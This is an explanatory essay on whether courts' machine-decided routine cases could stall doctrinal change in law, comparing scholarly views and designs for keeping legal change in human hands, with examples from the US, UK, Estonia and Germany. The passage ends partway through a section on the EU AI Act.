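# Keeping legal change in human hands when machines decide routine cases

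## How does law change through cases, and what could stop it if machines decide them?

Automated adjudication means using software instead of a person to issue the first binding decision in a dispute or claim. Its supporters expect it to be cheaper, faster and more consistent than human judging. Their argument is reasonable for most disputes, because most are routine, meaning that settled rules decide them without anyone having to choose between competing readings of the law.

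When courts settle disputes, they can also change the rules that judges apply in later cases. This can happen when a case depends on a question that the existing rules leave open, or when senior judges conclude that an existing rule is wrong. Lawyers call the body of rules on a subject its doctrine, and such a change is a doctrinal change. In common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, whole fields such as contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs) developed mainly in this way. If software makes most first decisions, fewer cases may reach anyone able to change a rule, and the changes humans do make may not be incorporated into the software.

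### Courts and precedent

A case begins at first instance, usually in a trial court, where a judge or jury hears the witnesses and decides what happened. The losing side can often appeal. In the American federal system, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's public information service, appeal judges hear no witnesses or new evidence and decide only whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the right law correctly. An apex court is the highest court for a question, and its rulings bind all the others. U.S. Courts also reports that the US Supreme Court accepts about 100 to 150 of the more than 7,000 cases that litigants ask it to review each year.

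The UK Supreme Court replaced a committee of the House of Lords as the country's highest court in October 2009, according to its *The Court and Legal System*. It hears arguable points of law of general public importance, but its *Role of the Supreme Court* explains that it cannot consider a case unless a lower court has already made an order in it. The judges with the most power over the law therefore depend on lower courts for their cases.

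A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must, or usually do, follow. Most decisions never become precedents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the parties to most cases agree about the law and disagree about who did what, and only a decision that resolves a dispute over the law itself creates a precedent. The binding part is the *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the disputed point, and not the judge's other remarks. Judges rarely write the ratio out in a fixed form, so later lawyers have to work out how far it reaches. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the court held the manufacturer liable to her although she had no contract with the firm. That ruling could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article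 that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Much law has depended on which reading is right, and lawyers settle that by reading the judges' reasons.

Rank matters too. Decisions of higher courts strictly bind lower ones, and most appeal courts follow their own earlier decisions unless special conditions hold.

### Extending, distinguishing, overruling

A judge extends a rule when the new facts fall outside any existing ratio but the reasons behind an earlier decision apply equally to them. For example, a rule that lets a person consent to a tattoo can easily be extended to decorative branding. Such analogies are not binding, so a judge who thinks an old rule misguided can decline to extend it. For centuries, English common law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. By the twentieth century, lawyers increasingly saw this rule as archaic and objectionable, and nobody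 proposed extending it to unmarried couples who lived together.

Distinguishing works in the other direction, by narrowing a rule. Suppose a trustee wrongly hands trust property to someone who paid nothing for it, and a court rules that the recipient must give it back. In a later case the recipient also paid nothing, but has relied on the gift by using the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it. Its ruling must keep every condition of the old one and add another, and the narrower rule must still support the result in the first case. Common lawyers tend to talk as if the exception had always been there, and theorists dispute whether the judge has changed a rule at all. The practical effect on the next recipient is the same either way. Distinguishing is so useful because every court may do it, including the lowest courts, which could never reject a higher court's ruling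 outright.

A court of sufficient rank can overrule an earlier decision, declaring it wrong and removing its legal force, normally for the past as well as the future. The US Supreme Court did this in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, which ended the constitutional protection of abortion that *Roe v. Wade* had established about fifty years before. In *Changing All the Time*, a 2023 student note, Norum uses the case to show how abruptly law that looked settled can change.

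Much of the change in the common law comes in steps smaller than an overruling, each of which may be too slight for a textbook to record. Judges take these steps partly in response to what the judge and scholar Oliver Wendell Holmes, in 1881, called "the felt necessities of the time". Lower courts also try out competing answers to a legal question before the highest court picks one, a process American lawyers call percolation. Both the small steps and the percolation happen in the courts where automation would come first.

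### Statutes and codes

A legislature can change a rule completely, in a fixed text, without waiting for a case, but it often learns from cases that a change is needed. Since 6 April 2007, landlords in England and Wales have had to protect their tenants' deposits in an authorised scheme. In *Superstrike v Rodrigues*, a landlord had taken a deposit before that date for a fixed-term tenancy that ended after it and was automatically followed by a periodic tenancy. The Court of Appeal held in 2013 that the periodic tenancy was a new one, as Pinsent Masons' *English landlords will not need to re-comply with tenancy deposit requirements* explains, so the deposit duties applied.

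Many landlords were suddenly in breach even though they had followed government advice, according to Shepperson in *Unpicking the Deregulation Act 2015*, and a landlord in breach could lose the right to evict without giving a reason. A county court then added to landlords' burden, though its decision bound no other court, as Gatehouse Law pointed out at the time in *the strike down of superstrike where are we now with tenancy deposits*. Parliament stepped in with the Deregulation Act 2015, and the *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* (2015) give the Court of Appeal's decision as the reason for the new provisions. The problem came to light only because two parties went to court over it, before judges who could rule on the law.

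Civil-law systems, which most of continental Europe uses, start from codes, and in France the official view is that judges apply the law and do not make it. A French ruling on civil wrongs has to cite at least one of a handful of short articles in the Civil Code, and it does not mention earlier cases. Yet lawyers arguing about those articles in court cite a vast body of earlier cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this area of law is partly judge-made in substance if not in form. It also says that court decisions have played at least a supporting part in every modern legal system. Automation therefore raises the problem in France as well as in England, although a French lawyer might describe it differently.

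### Technological-legal lock-in

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2019) named this worry in the title of her paper, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*. She was writing about hybrid systems, in which software decides or recommends and humans handle appeals and exceptions. She argues that putting rules and procedures into algorithms gives them "a new kind of permanency", on top of the caution that precedent already builds into the common law.

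Automation could slow legal change partly because inertia and lobbying can make an algorithm as hard to amend as a statute. Fewer people will try to amend it, because code is harder to see. Citizens are less likely to notice that an online form has no box for their argument than that a legislature has passed a law. Judges also keep up with social change more or less without trying, since they live through it like everyone else and eventually retire. A model trained on past decisions needs retraining on new ones, and Crootof expects hybrid systems to lag behind the times unless someone enforces frequent updates and sets money aside for them.

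In the most important step of her argument, Crootof argues that the humans in the system are unlikely to spot the trouble. Designers bring in software partly to confine human discretion to outliers, but a general shift in social norms does not produce outliers. It makes a whole class of ordinary-looking results unfair at once, so no single result looks odd beside the others. Humans who have come to trust the software, or who have lost the habit of judging for themselves, are even less likely to object.

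Automated enforcement may lock in a programmer's interpretation of a law, made without a judge, rather than the rule lawmakers had in mind. Crootof describes an experiment by Shay, Hartzog and colleagues in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce New York speed limits. For the same driving, programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. The letter-of-the-law programs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 453 tickets.

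Crootof's case rests on argument and on examples from outside the courts, such as an Amazon recruiting program that learned from past hiring to mark women down. She cites no court whose law has demonstrably stopped changing. Some of what she wrote in 2019 about the clumsiness of legal AI is also out of date, since Lawfare puts the best model's accuracy on LegalBench, a leading set of legal tasks, at nearly 89 percent. Better software does not prevent lock-in, however, because a system that applies today's rule perfectly will keep applying it after the rule stops making sense. Crootof grants that lock-in is not always bad. Societies sometimes make a rule hard to change on purpose, as they do with constitutions. She objects that when machines decide cases, the companies that build the software would often choose which rules to fix in place, and that even an elected legislature would be binding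 its successors.

Thompson (2026), an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Hyperlaw* that AI could instead speed up legal change. He starts from the premise that common law changes faster when more disputes go to trial. AI makes lawyers cheaper, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides would accept and sends more disputes to court. It also helps people write fuller contracts, which prevents some disputes, so he expects the law to speed up where contracts are rare, as in tort. But in his model, each extra case gives a court an opportunity to adjust precedent. Software that only applies existing rules would decide the extra claims without changing precedent, unless they reached humans on appeal. Thompson adds that courts might respond to the extra litigation by raising fees or restricting who can sue.

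### Four designs and an invented tribunal

People disagree about whether humans should keep control of legal change. Norum fears that people will lose their connection to the law, while others would be content to let machines develop it. Those who want humans to keep control have four main designs to choose from.

- With a novelty flag, the software marks a case as unlike those it was built for and passes it to a human.
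- With human appeal and apex courts, the software decides at first instance only, and human judges hear every challenge above that level.
- With a referred question, the software stops a case, puts the doubtful point of law to a human court and applies the answer.
- With scheduled review, a court or legislature re-examines the rules that the software applies at fixed intervals, whether or not anybody has complained.

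To compare them, suppose an automated tribunal for England and Wales decides 100,000 tenancy-deposit claims a year. That is a little over twice the real volume: Property118's *Cleaning accounts for 65% of deposit disputes* (2025) reported 42,242 adjudications, or 0.91 percent of protected deposits. The sums are modest, with an average deposit of £1,175 in 2024/25 according to figures published by the NRLA, the landlords' association. The basic rules are simple. According to the UK government's guide *Tenancy deposit protection*, tenants get the money back if they keep to the tenancy agreement, do no damage, and pay the rent and bills.

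Of the 100,000 claims, 500 raise a question that the rules do not settle. For example, if a tenant installed an electric-car charger with the landlord's consent and left it on the wall, does it count as damage, so that the landlord can deduct the cost of removing it? Some of these questions will come up dozens of times and others only once.

The other 99,500 are routine, but they can hide a different problem. Suppose a settled rule treats an unmown lawn as neglect, and over ten years most people come to see long grass as good gardening. Every lawn deduction would still look routine, so none would be among the 500.

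Five questions will serve as tests of any design. A failure on any of them can leave the next tenant under the old rule.

1. Does anyone notice the need for change? The charger claims look odd on their face, and a person or a program might pick them out. Nothing in a single lawn claim gives it away.
2. Does a suitable case reach a human with power to change the rule? An official who can correct one tenant's refund, but cannot say how the tribunal should treat the next charger, does not count. The case also has to turn on the open question. If the charger's owner owes three months' rent and will lose the deposit anyway, nobody needs to decide about the charger.
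3. Does that human have enough varied information and argument? One appeal brings one flat and one lease. A judge about to make a rule for all chargers would want to know about houses and shared car parks as well, and to hear somebody argue each side properly, which is a lot to expect in a dispute over £1,175.
4. Does the answer come in time? Parliament took about two years to deal with *Superstrike*. At the invented tribunal's pace, two years means 200,000 decisions, 1,000 of them on open questions.
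5. Does the answer alter later machine decisions? A judgment is a document written for lawyers, and someone has to turn it into different behaviour by the software. The steps by which a human ruling or a new statute does this are the return path. Without one, a tenant could win on the charger in the highest court in the country while the tribunal went on making the same deduction from everyone else.

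## Why reserve legal change to humans, and who disagrees?

All four designs make some people wait for a human when software could have answered them at once. Whether the delay is justified depends on why humans should control legal change, and the scholars and judges who favour human control give different reasons. Some believe that humans do the job better. Others believe that whoever makes law should answer to the people who live under it, however good a machine might be. A further worry is that a society that handed the job over and regretted it might be unable to take it back. Better software weakens the argument from competence, has little bearing on the argument from legitimacy, and may strengthen the worry about reversibility, since people would have less reason to keep up their own skills.

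### Hard cases and human judgment

The American legal scholar Tim Wu (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, predicts that the first replacement for human-only courts will be a hybrid, in which machines make the routine decisions and humans take the hard cases. He counts a case as hard when the limits of a rule are unclear, two rules conflict, or enforcing a rule involves other principles. Software that only followed the rules would sometimes give absurd or dangerous results. Courts add judgment, which he describes as something like moral reasoning, a sensitivity to evolving norms or a practical sense of what works. He compares this to an airliner, which computers fly most of the time while a pilot handles the emergencies. His main evidence comes from social media, where the big platforms automated much of their policing of hate speech but still set up human bodies, such as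 Facebook's review board, for the hardest questions.

Wu wants courts to automate more of their work because he thinks thousands of routine matters waste judges' attention. He would start with procedure, such as the filing of motions, and calls the use of software in bail and sentencing "exactly backward". Judges would then have time for the hard cases, or to determine which cases are hard. Sorting cases matters as much to legal change as deciding them. In the invented deposit tribunal, a human sorter would have to look at all 100,000 claims, which would use up much of the saving. If software does the first sort, the 500 open claims reach a judge only when the software identifies them as open.

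Crootof also thinks humans have better judgment, partly because judges pick up changing norms by living through them. Designers can build human understanding into a program, but they do it beforehand, perhaps years earlier and in a different culture. She does not conclude that courts should keep machines out. Hybrid systems are spreading before their structure has settled, and she thinks there is limited time to design them well. The human in such a system needs to understand what the software can and cannot do and have a reason to keep exercising judgment. Otherwise, that person becomes a figurehead, or a scapegoat when something goes wrong.

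Both wrote in 2019, when Wu's examples of machine success were chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he accepted that software might one day match human judgment. Judges now disagree about how long the human advantage will last. Browning's *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?* (2025) says that no AI tool can ever replicate a judge's legal reasoning, empathy, regard for fairness and commitment to ethics. In his 2023 year-end report, the US chief justice, John Roberts, predicted only that "human judges will be around for a while" (Lat, *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*). Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, thinks it arguable that humans are better at equity and mercy, and says that they are better at reasoning "at the moment (though this may change)" (*AI and Civil Justice*, 2026). If legal change were reserved to humans only because they are better at it,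 the rule would need a date for checking whether they still are.

### Volokh's persuasion test

If software did catch up, the UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would let it develop the law as well as apply it. He evaluates judges by what they produce, regardless of how they produce it. He proposes a Modified John Henry Test, named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The standard depends on the job, so a program meant for the US Supreme Court would have to match the experienced appeal judges who usually serve there.

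Volokh would have the panel grade AI judges on how persuasive their arguments are, because a panel persuaded by the argument for a result has concluded that the result is correct. A program that could write winning briefs for either side would therefore need only one more component to act as a judge, one that compares the best arguments for each outcome and picks the most persuasive. He expects this link between advocacy and judging to be his most controversial claim. Courts could introduce such a program gradually, first letting it draft opinions for a judge to review and later, if judges consistently adopted the drafts, letting it decide.

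He applies the same test to opinions that interpret statutes or alter the common law. He thinks this work is less dramatic than people suppose, because most of it involves technical questions and modest changes. In the Supreme Court terms he cites, about half the opinions were unanimous, and more than two-thirds had at most two dissenting votes.

One objection is that making a rule requires predicting how people will react to it and where it will be awkward to apply. Volokh accepts that machines may never manage this, in which case they should not develop the law, but he points out that humans are not good at it either. He also concedes that his test is weak here, since evaluators who find a machine's prediction plausible may share its mistake. Another objection is that a program cannot feel the loss of liberty or dignity. Volokh replies that if a machine's translation of a poem moves its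 readers, it does not matter that the machine felt nothing.

People also disagree about what makes a good judge, so Volokh expects rival AI judges with different philosophies. He would let elected politicians sit on the panel that chooses between them. For disputes that depend on a society's deepest values, such as abortion, he suggests an all-human Highest Constitutional Council that could review an AI Supreme Court's decisions. He imagines that the AI would still do 90 percent of the chief justice's job.

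Volokh's argument is conditional, and he allows that nobody may ever build such a judge. But persuasiveness seems a better test of how well a judge applies law than of how well it makes law. Experts can check an opinion that applies a rule against the rule. When an opinion makes a new rule, much of what matters happens later, where the panel can't see it. An opinion that let landlords deduct the cost of removing car chargers might persuade every expert, yet lead tenants to stop installing chargers within a few years. Volokh could fairly answer that human judges' opinions carry the same risk, but they carry it on a smaller scale. As Crootof points out, a human judge's errors stay within that judge's cases, while a program repeats its errors wherever it runs.

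### Who should answer for the law?

Even if a machine wrote the best opinion, the losing party could be left with nobody to hold responsible for it. Frank Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that a responsible person must express the reasons for legal decisions in language. In his view, automation shifts responsibility from judges and lawyers to the people who write the code, and accountability breaks down unless particular people have to explain what the code decides. He accepts a chatbot issuing fishing licences, but in harder areas he wants software to assist professionals without replacing them.

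Volokh has a partial answer. Elected politicians could choose the AI judge, as the president and Senate choose justices now, though the United States would probably have to amend its Constitution first. They could also question it more closely than human nominees, who refuse to say how they would decide future cases, partly for fear of seeming to commit themselves, a concern that wouldn't apply to a program. An AI judge chosen this way would have about as much democratic backing as a human judge, although a private company might still have built it.

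Briggs thinks the public should decide whether courts use such judges at all, and for which kinds of case. He calls this a "democratic question", above all for taxpayers, because they would have to pay for the human alternative. He expects a "tsunami" of small and medium civil claims, because free AI tools can now draft claims for people without lawyers and advise them. The courts cannot easily hire more judges to cope. The civil courts of England and Wales once made an operating surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic and has not returned. Tools that summarise documents or help with research will not save enough time either, so there will be pressure to replace the judge.

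He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human if they stood to lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or faced financial ruin. This is an experienced judge's impression from discussions during a review of the civil courts ten years ago, not a survey result, and he thinks the line between the two kinds of case may move. He also warns that if an AI system planned the work and drafted the judgment, and a judge merely approved it, litigants might reasonably doubt that a human had decided their case.

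Sir Geoffrey Vos heads civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, and his speeches this year show how hard it is to maintain a line between human and machine decisions. In February he said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives" (New Law Journal, *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age*, 2026). By the end of April he was saying that "basic economics" made it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions (Local Government Lawyer, *Routine judicial decision-making “will be informed or directed by machines”*). In August he told an audience in Sydney that lawyers and judges should resist autonomous machine decisions made without the parties' fully informed consent (Sinha, *UK judge says AI will decide cases*, 2026).

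Two people's consent may be a good reason to let a machine settle their dispute, but it cannot justify letting the machine change the rule, because the new rule also binds later tenants and landlords who never consented. They have a say only if whoever makes the rule is accountable to them in some way, so Briggs's democratic question matters more for making law than for applying it.

Some American proposals would give judges more say over how courts use AI. An article described in beSpacific's *AI Jurisprudence* calls for a "judge-led framework" of seven principles for AI in US courts. In *Beyond chatbots*, Judge Karin Schwartz (2026) asks California's judiciary to evaluate openly when AI could responsibly help with adjudication. Judges know the work best, but they also have a personal interest in the outcome. Paar (2026) believes that making room for AI judges would require radically rethinking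 the judiciary's role in democratic societies, and thus law itself. It is hard to leave a change that large to a committee of judges.

### Codified justice and the way back

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, have a different concern, that using machines could change what people want from courts. They contrast equitable justice, which relies on discretion and moral judgment, with codified justice, which applies standard rules in the same way to everyone. AI provides codified justice cheaply and appears impartial. The firms that sell it have an incentive to dwell on human judges' failings, many of them real. As faith in discretion declines, demand for AI grows, which pushes the law further towards standard rules.

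The drift could change the content of the law. Some American law makes it murder to kill with a "malignant heart", a moral idea that software would struggle to measure. Re and Solow-Niederman imagine lawmakers redefining the crime in terms a machine can handle. Reserving legal change to humans would not prevent this, because human lawmakers would make the change themselves, through the proper channels, under pressure to fit the law to the software's limits.

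Re and Solow-Niederman consider several responses. Courts could experiment by testing AI in low-stakes cases with the litigants' consent, although trial and error is hard to defend when someone's rights are at stake. Programmers could try to build discretion into the software and update it as values change, but even if that worked, it would do little to stop people losing interest in human discretion. Governments could shape the market by buying only from non-profit suppliers, building a public system of their own or giving independent ethicists a formal role. However, precise legal requirements will soon be out of date, while vaguer ones leave room for the people applying them to drift. The two scholars still see a larger role for government in this market as the most promising response.

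The remaining response, a division of labour, is the closest to the designs compared here. Humans and machines could work together on the same decision, or each could take separate ones. The split might follow subject matter, with no automated judging in criminal cases, or function. In appeal courts, for instance, humans could make the rules while machines applied them. But nobody can know the right balance between humans and machines without trying several, and a poor choice could combine the faults of both. Judges might also lose standing and become what the article calls "adjudicatory tech support".

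A review on Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, illustrates the division with football's video assistant referees. Video generally settles whether a goal was scored, while the referee on the pitch decides penalties and sendings-off with advice from video. The reviewer thinks the technology may still pull referees away from their traditional sense of fairness and towards the letter of the rules, and says it is too soon to tell whether that is good for the game.

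If the drift proves to be a mistake, a society would need people able to reverse it. Even for the airliner, Wu's model of a successful hybrid, Crootof cites a report that pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of where they were after autopilots arrived. Briggs fears the same loss of skill in judges who only review drafts. Volokh accepts in a footnote that reliance on AI judges could leave far fewer people who know the law, though he expects enough scholars and activists to remain to evaluate the machines. These are analogies and predictions, since no court system has yet gone far enough to test them. They still suggest a reason to keep humans in charge of some legal change even if software became better at it, because the people who might have to take the work back would stay in practice.

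### Small claimants, slow courts and a blurred line

Reserving important decisions for humans can seem to give small claimants a lesser justice. In Legal Futures' *Vos*, the Master of the Rolls predicts that people will probably accept machines in small disputes "on economic grounds", which doesn't mean they would prefer them. But many small claimants get no judge at present. Briggs's 2016 civil courts review found very poor access to justice for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much and the loser may have to pay the other side's costs. Yonathan Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that courts have historically dealt with rising caseloads by shrinking people's rights, and that adopting AI would be better. Human decisions can also be hurried. In Brazil, where the backlog is about 80 million cases, a study that Briggs cites found that judges issue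 an average of nine decisions per working day. For someone owed £1,175, a quick machine decision with a right to challenge it may well be an improvement. Daily Journal's *The agentic referee* describes such an arrangement, in which the parties agree to let AI propose a ruling and a judge independently decides any point that either party contests.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the law that applies to small claimants. Briggs's taxpayers divide cases between judges and machines by what a person stands to lose, while Wu divides them by how hard the legal question is. If courts followed only the taxpayers' rule, every deposit claim would go to the machine, including the one about the car charger. The law on tenancy deposits would then stop developing, while the law on large commercial contracts would not. Wu's rule avoids this, but the tenant with the charger may have to wait for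 a judge because her question matters to other people. If Vos's consent rule allowed her to choose the machine instead, she probably would, and her question would go unanswered.

Defenders of human control must also admit that human courts can be very slow to change. The rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife lasted for centuries under human judges. Volokh notes that critics call human judging too conservative because influential judges hold on to the values they grew up with. He suggests that evaluators more in step with current attitudes could choose AI judges who share those attitudes, and replace them every few years. Re and Solow-Niederman, like Crootof, reply that a human bench also renews itself without anyone planning it. They say the US Supreme Court seemed to change its views at once after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again after the publicity about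 abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. Neither example shows how quickly courts usually change. Volokh's proposal would also keep humans in control of legal change, since his evaluators would bring it about by choosing a different AI judge. But they would have to know that a rule needed changing before they could look for an AI judge that would change it, and court cases are one of the main ways people find that out.

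The blurred line between applying law and making it causes more trouble for all four designs. Volokh himself observes that applying settled law can develop it. American police need "probable cause" for many searches, and each ruling on whether they had it helps show what the phrase means. Many courts deal with this by marking opinions that only apply settled law as "unpublished", which means later courts need not follow them.

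That label governs a decision's authority but does little to reduce its influence. If the deposit tribunal always treated picture hooks as damage, landlords would deduct for them and tenants would stop arguing, even though no decision set a binding precedent. After a few years the tribunal's practice would look like a rule, and a human court might hesitate to change it because so many people had relied on it. The tribunal's founding statute could provide that its past results carry no authority, however many there are, so that the first judge to hear a picture-hook dispute could decide it afresh.

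## What do machines decide today, and what has the law already kept for humans?

No court is known to run anything like the invented deposit tribunal. As of October 2026, judges use AI mainly to summarise papers, research the law and draft rulings, and they remain responsible for what they sign. One large arbitration body lets software draft a whole award for a human arbitrator to approve. Software that decides cases without anyone checking the result is used mainly in public administration and in the part of the court system that collects uncontested debts. Several countries' laws already reserve some role for humans, but most of these rules protect the person whose case is being decided and do little for the development of the law.

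### Judges who receive drafts

In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court, one of the largest trial courts in the United States, began testing Learned Hand, a program that summarizes hundreds of pages of legal argument and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of the judge's writing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, half a dozen civil judges have access to it. They must review and edit a draft before adopting it, but no rule requires them to tell the parties they used one. The contract runs into early 2027 and costs a little over $300,000.

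The court gave a different account to CalMatters, a Californian news organisation. A spokesperson said the tests used motions (requests for a ruling) that judges had already decided, and that the court was months or even years away from putting such a tool into service. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether plaintiffs knew the tool was being tried on theirs. So it is unclear whether anyone in Los Angeles has yet received a ruling first drafted by a machine.

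Some local lawyers worry that a draft will influence the judge who edits it. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that even a human clerk's tentative view greatly affects an undecided judge. A judge outside the pilot agreed that the software's answer would become a reference point, even for someone who rejected it. If they are right, the effect on legal change could be larger than the effect on accuracy. A draft that applies an earlier case smoothly gives the judge less reason to look for grounds to distinguish that case. This is a guess, but the pilot could test it by comparing how often judges distinguish cases with and without a draft. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results when CalMatters reported on the pilot.

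The Michigan Supreme Court's use of the same software deserves more attention than the Los Angeles pilot. Since the summer of 2025 the court has used it to review applications for permission to appeal, from which the judges choose the legal questions they will settle. If a summary made a new question look familiar, the judges might reject the application, and nobody outside the court would know that they had missed a chance to develop the law.

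English civil courts use almost no AI to manage or decide cases, according to Briggs, though he cites a tax judge who said in a 2025 decision that he had used AI to help produce it.

### The American Arbitration Association's draft awards

In arbitration, people agree to have a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large arbitration provider, goes further than Los Angeles in handing work to software. On 3 November 2025, it launched its AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (AAA, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It has since added commercial cases of the same type. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

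The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a process that both parties must opt into. They file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the software summarises them. The parties can correct these summaries before a human arbitrator reads them. The software then analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. Finally, the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed.

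In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) argues that AI does not bring a human arbitrator's professional responsibility to a case, and that no award is final until the arbitrator signs it. But when Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* examined the scheme, the AAA had given no firm guidance on how closely the arbitrator must review the submissions or the draft.

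Hardly anyone seems to have used the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, says that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. That month Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to go first. The AAA advertises decisions 20 to 25 percent faster and savings of 35 percent or more, but gives no number of cases. The National Law Review attributes similar figures to early testing, and the AAA's figures are best read as test results until it publishes a count.

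Even a popular AI Arbitrator would have little direct effect on precedent, because arbitrators' awards do not bind courts and are generally confidential. A construction dispute that goes to a human arbitrator already sets no precedent. The AAA charges $2,500 to file a claim, according to Mondaq, and the risk is that if cheap arbitration drew in disputes that people would otherwise have taken to court, judges would see fewer of them.

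### Estonia's robot judge

Estonia's "robot judge", the most famous automated court, never existed. In April 2019, two weeks after an article in *Wired* carried the story, *Estonia set to introduce 'AI judge' in small claims court* (Vasdani, 2019) reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to help design a robot judge for disputes under €7,000. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the *Wired* article misleading and said the Estonian public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition to start one.

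The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment. In this procedure, a creditor claims a sum of money and the debtor gets a chance to object. If the debtor doesn't object, the court orders payment without a trial. An objection can turn the matter into an ordinary lawsuit. Estonian law now allows the court's information system to issue the order automatically once it has verified that the legal conditions are met, although a judge or assistant judge may also issue it. Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, reports that Estonia's district courts received 31,120 of these matters in 2025, compared with 37,538 other civil matters.

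This is the closest any court seems to have come to issuing judgments that no human has reviewed, but the system is far from an AI judge because it only checks fixed conditions and doesn't weigh arguments. In October 2025 a lawyer at Latvia's justice ministry, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025), in *EOPP and the Estonian Code of Civil Procedure*, told her Estonian counterparts that Latvia also planned payment orders that "would not be made by a judge or any other person". She asked whether the Estonian procedure had ever produced an erroneous order, and how people could appeal.

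Estonia has had trouble with payment orders, though not because of a software error. Under the procedure, a lender can claim up to €8,000 if the debtor raises no substantial objection. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that in many of these cases lenders ignored the principles of responsible lending. After long deliberation, the judges concluded that the procedure was unsuitable for consumer credit, and the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said it needed revising.

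The payday loans resemble the lawn deductions in the invented tribunal. Each claim was an unpaid debt that nobody disputed, and the fault was apparent only across many claims. Estonian judges spotted the pattern and could act on it, but it is an open question whether they would have done so if software had already been handling every claim alone. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a set of slides by Lauri, an adviser at the justice ministry, now lists responsible-lending checks among the things AI can do to a filing before it reaches a judge, and gives AI-written first drafts of judgments as a next step.

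### Permits without an official

Government agencies have gone further than courts in automating decisions. German tax offices can assess a tax return with no official involved, and in Australia's Robodebt scheme the government used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. These agency decisions are often the first binding ones, and a court reviews them only if somebody sues.

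In Estonia, the Environmental Board, a state agency, automatically issued permits for land in a protected "green network". The local municipality had not specified how to protect the area, which left the Board broad discretion. The Board's programmers had not built the area's requirements into the system, so it granted the permits without considering them. According to slides that Pilving, a judge of the Estonian Supreme Court, prepared for a talk in Kyiv, the court declared the permits unlawful and held that automated decisions must meet the same standards as any other administrative decision. An agency may automate standard decisions even where the law gives it discretion, but a human official must decide complex or atypical cases.

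The Estonian court in effect required a novelty flag, since an agency cannot send atypical cases to an official unless it can recognise them. The court did not give the official power to change the rules for later cases.

### Keeping discretion for officials

Rules that limit automation can reserve for humans the decision in an individual case, the use of discretion, or the power to change the rule that later cases will follow. Germany reserves the use of discretion. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an agency may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and there is "neither discretion nor a margin of assessment". Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between lawful outcomes. A margin of assessment is the latitude courts give officials over certain judgments, such as the marking of an exam. The Estonian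 court's rule is looser, since it lets software handle standard discretionary decisions.

Section 35a reserves discretionary decisions for humans, but it can leave unsettled questions of law to machines, because German courts normally treat a vague word in a statute as having one correct meaning, which they can check in full. If a statute let a German agency automate its handling of tenancy deposits, the agency could leave software to decide whether a wall-mounted car charger counts as "damage", even if no court had ever considered the question. A human official would still have to decide whether to let a tenant pay by instalments, if the statute left that to the agency's choice, even though the answer might affect nobody else. Section 35a governs only administrative decisions, and the legislature can override it with a more specific statute. For courts, Germany's constitution entrusts judicial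 power to "the judges", which lawyers generally take to mean human ones.

### Keeping the decision in each case

Most rules about courts require a human to make or at least approve each decision. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this indirectly. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to "assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and the law", or to help apply the law to particular facts. It treats similar tools in arbitration and other private dispute resolution the same way. Purely administrative tools, such as programs that remove names from judgments, are excluded.

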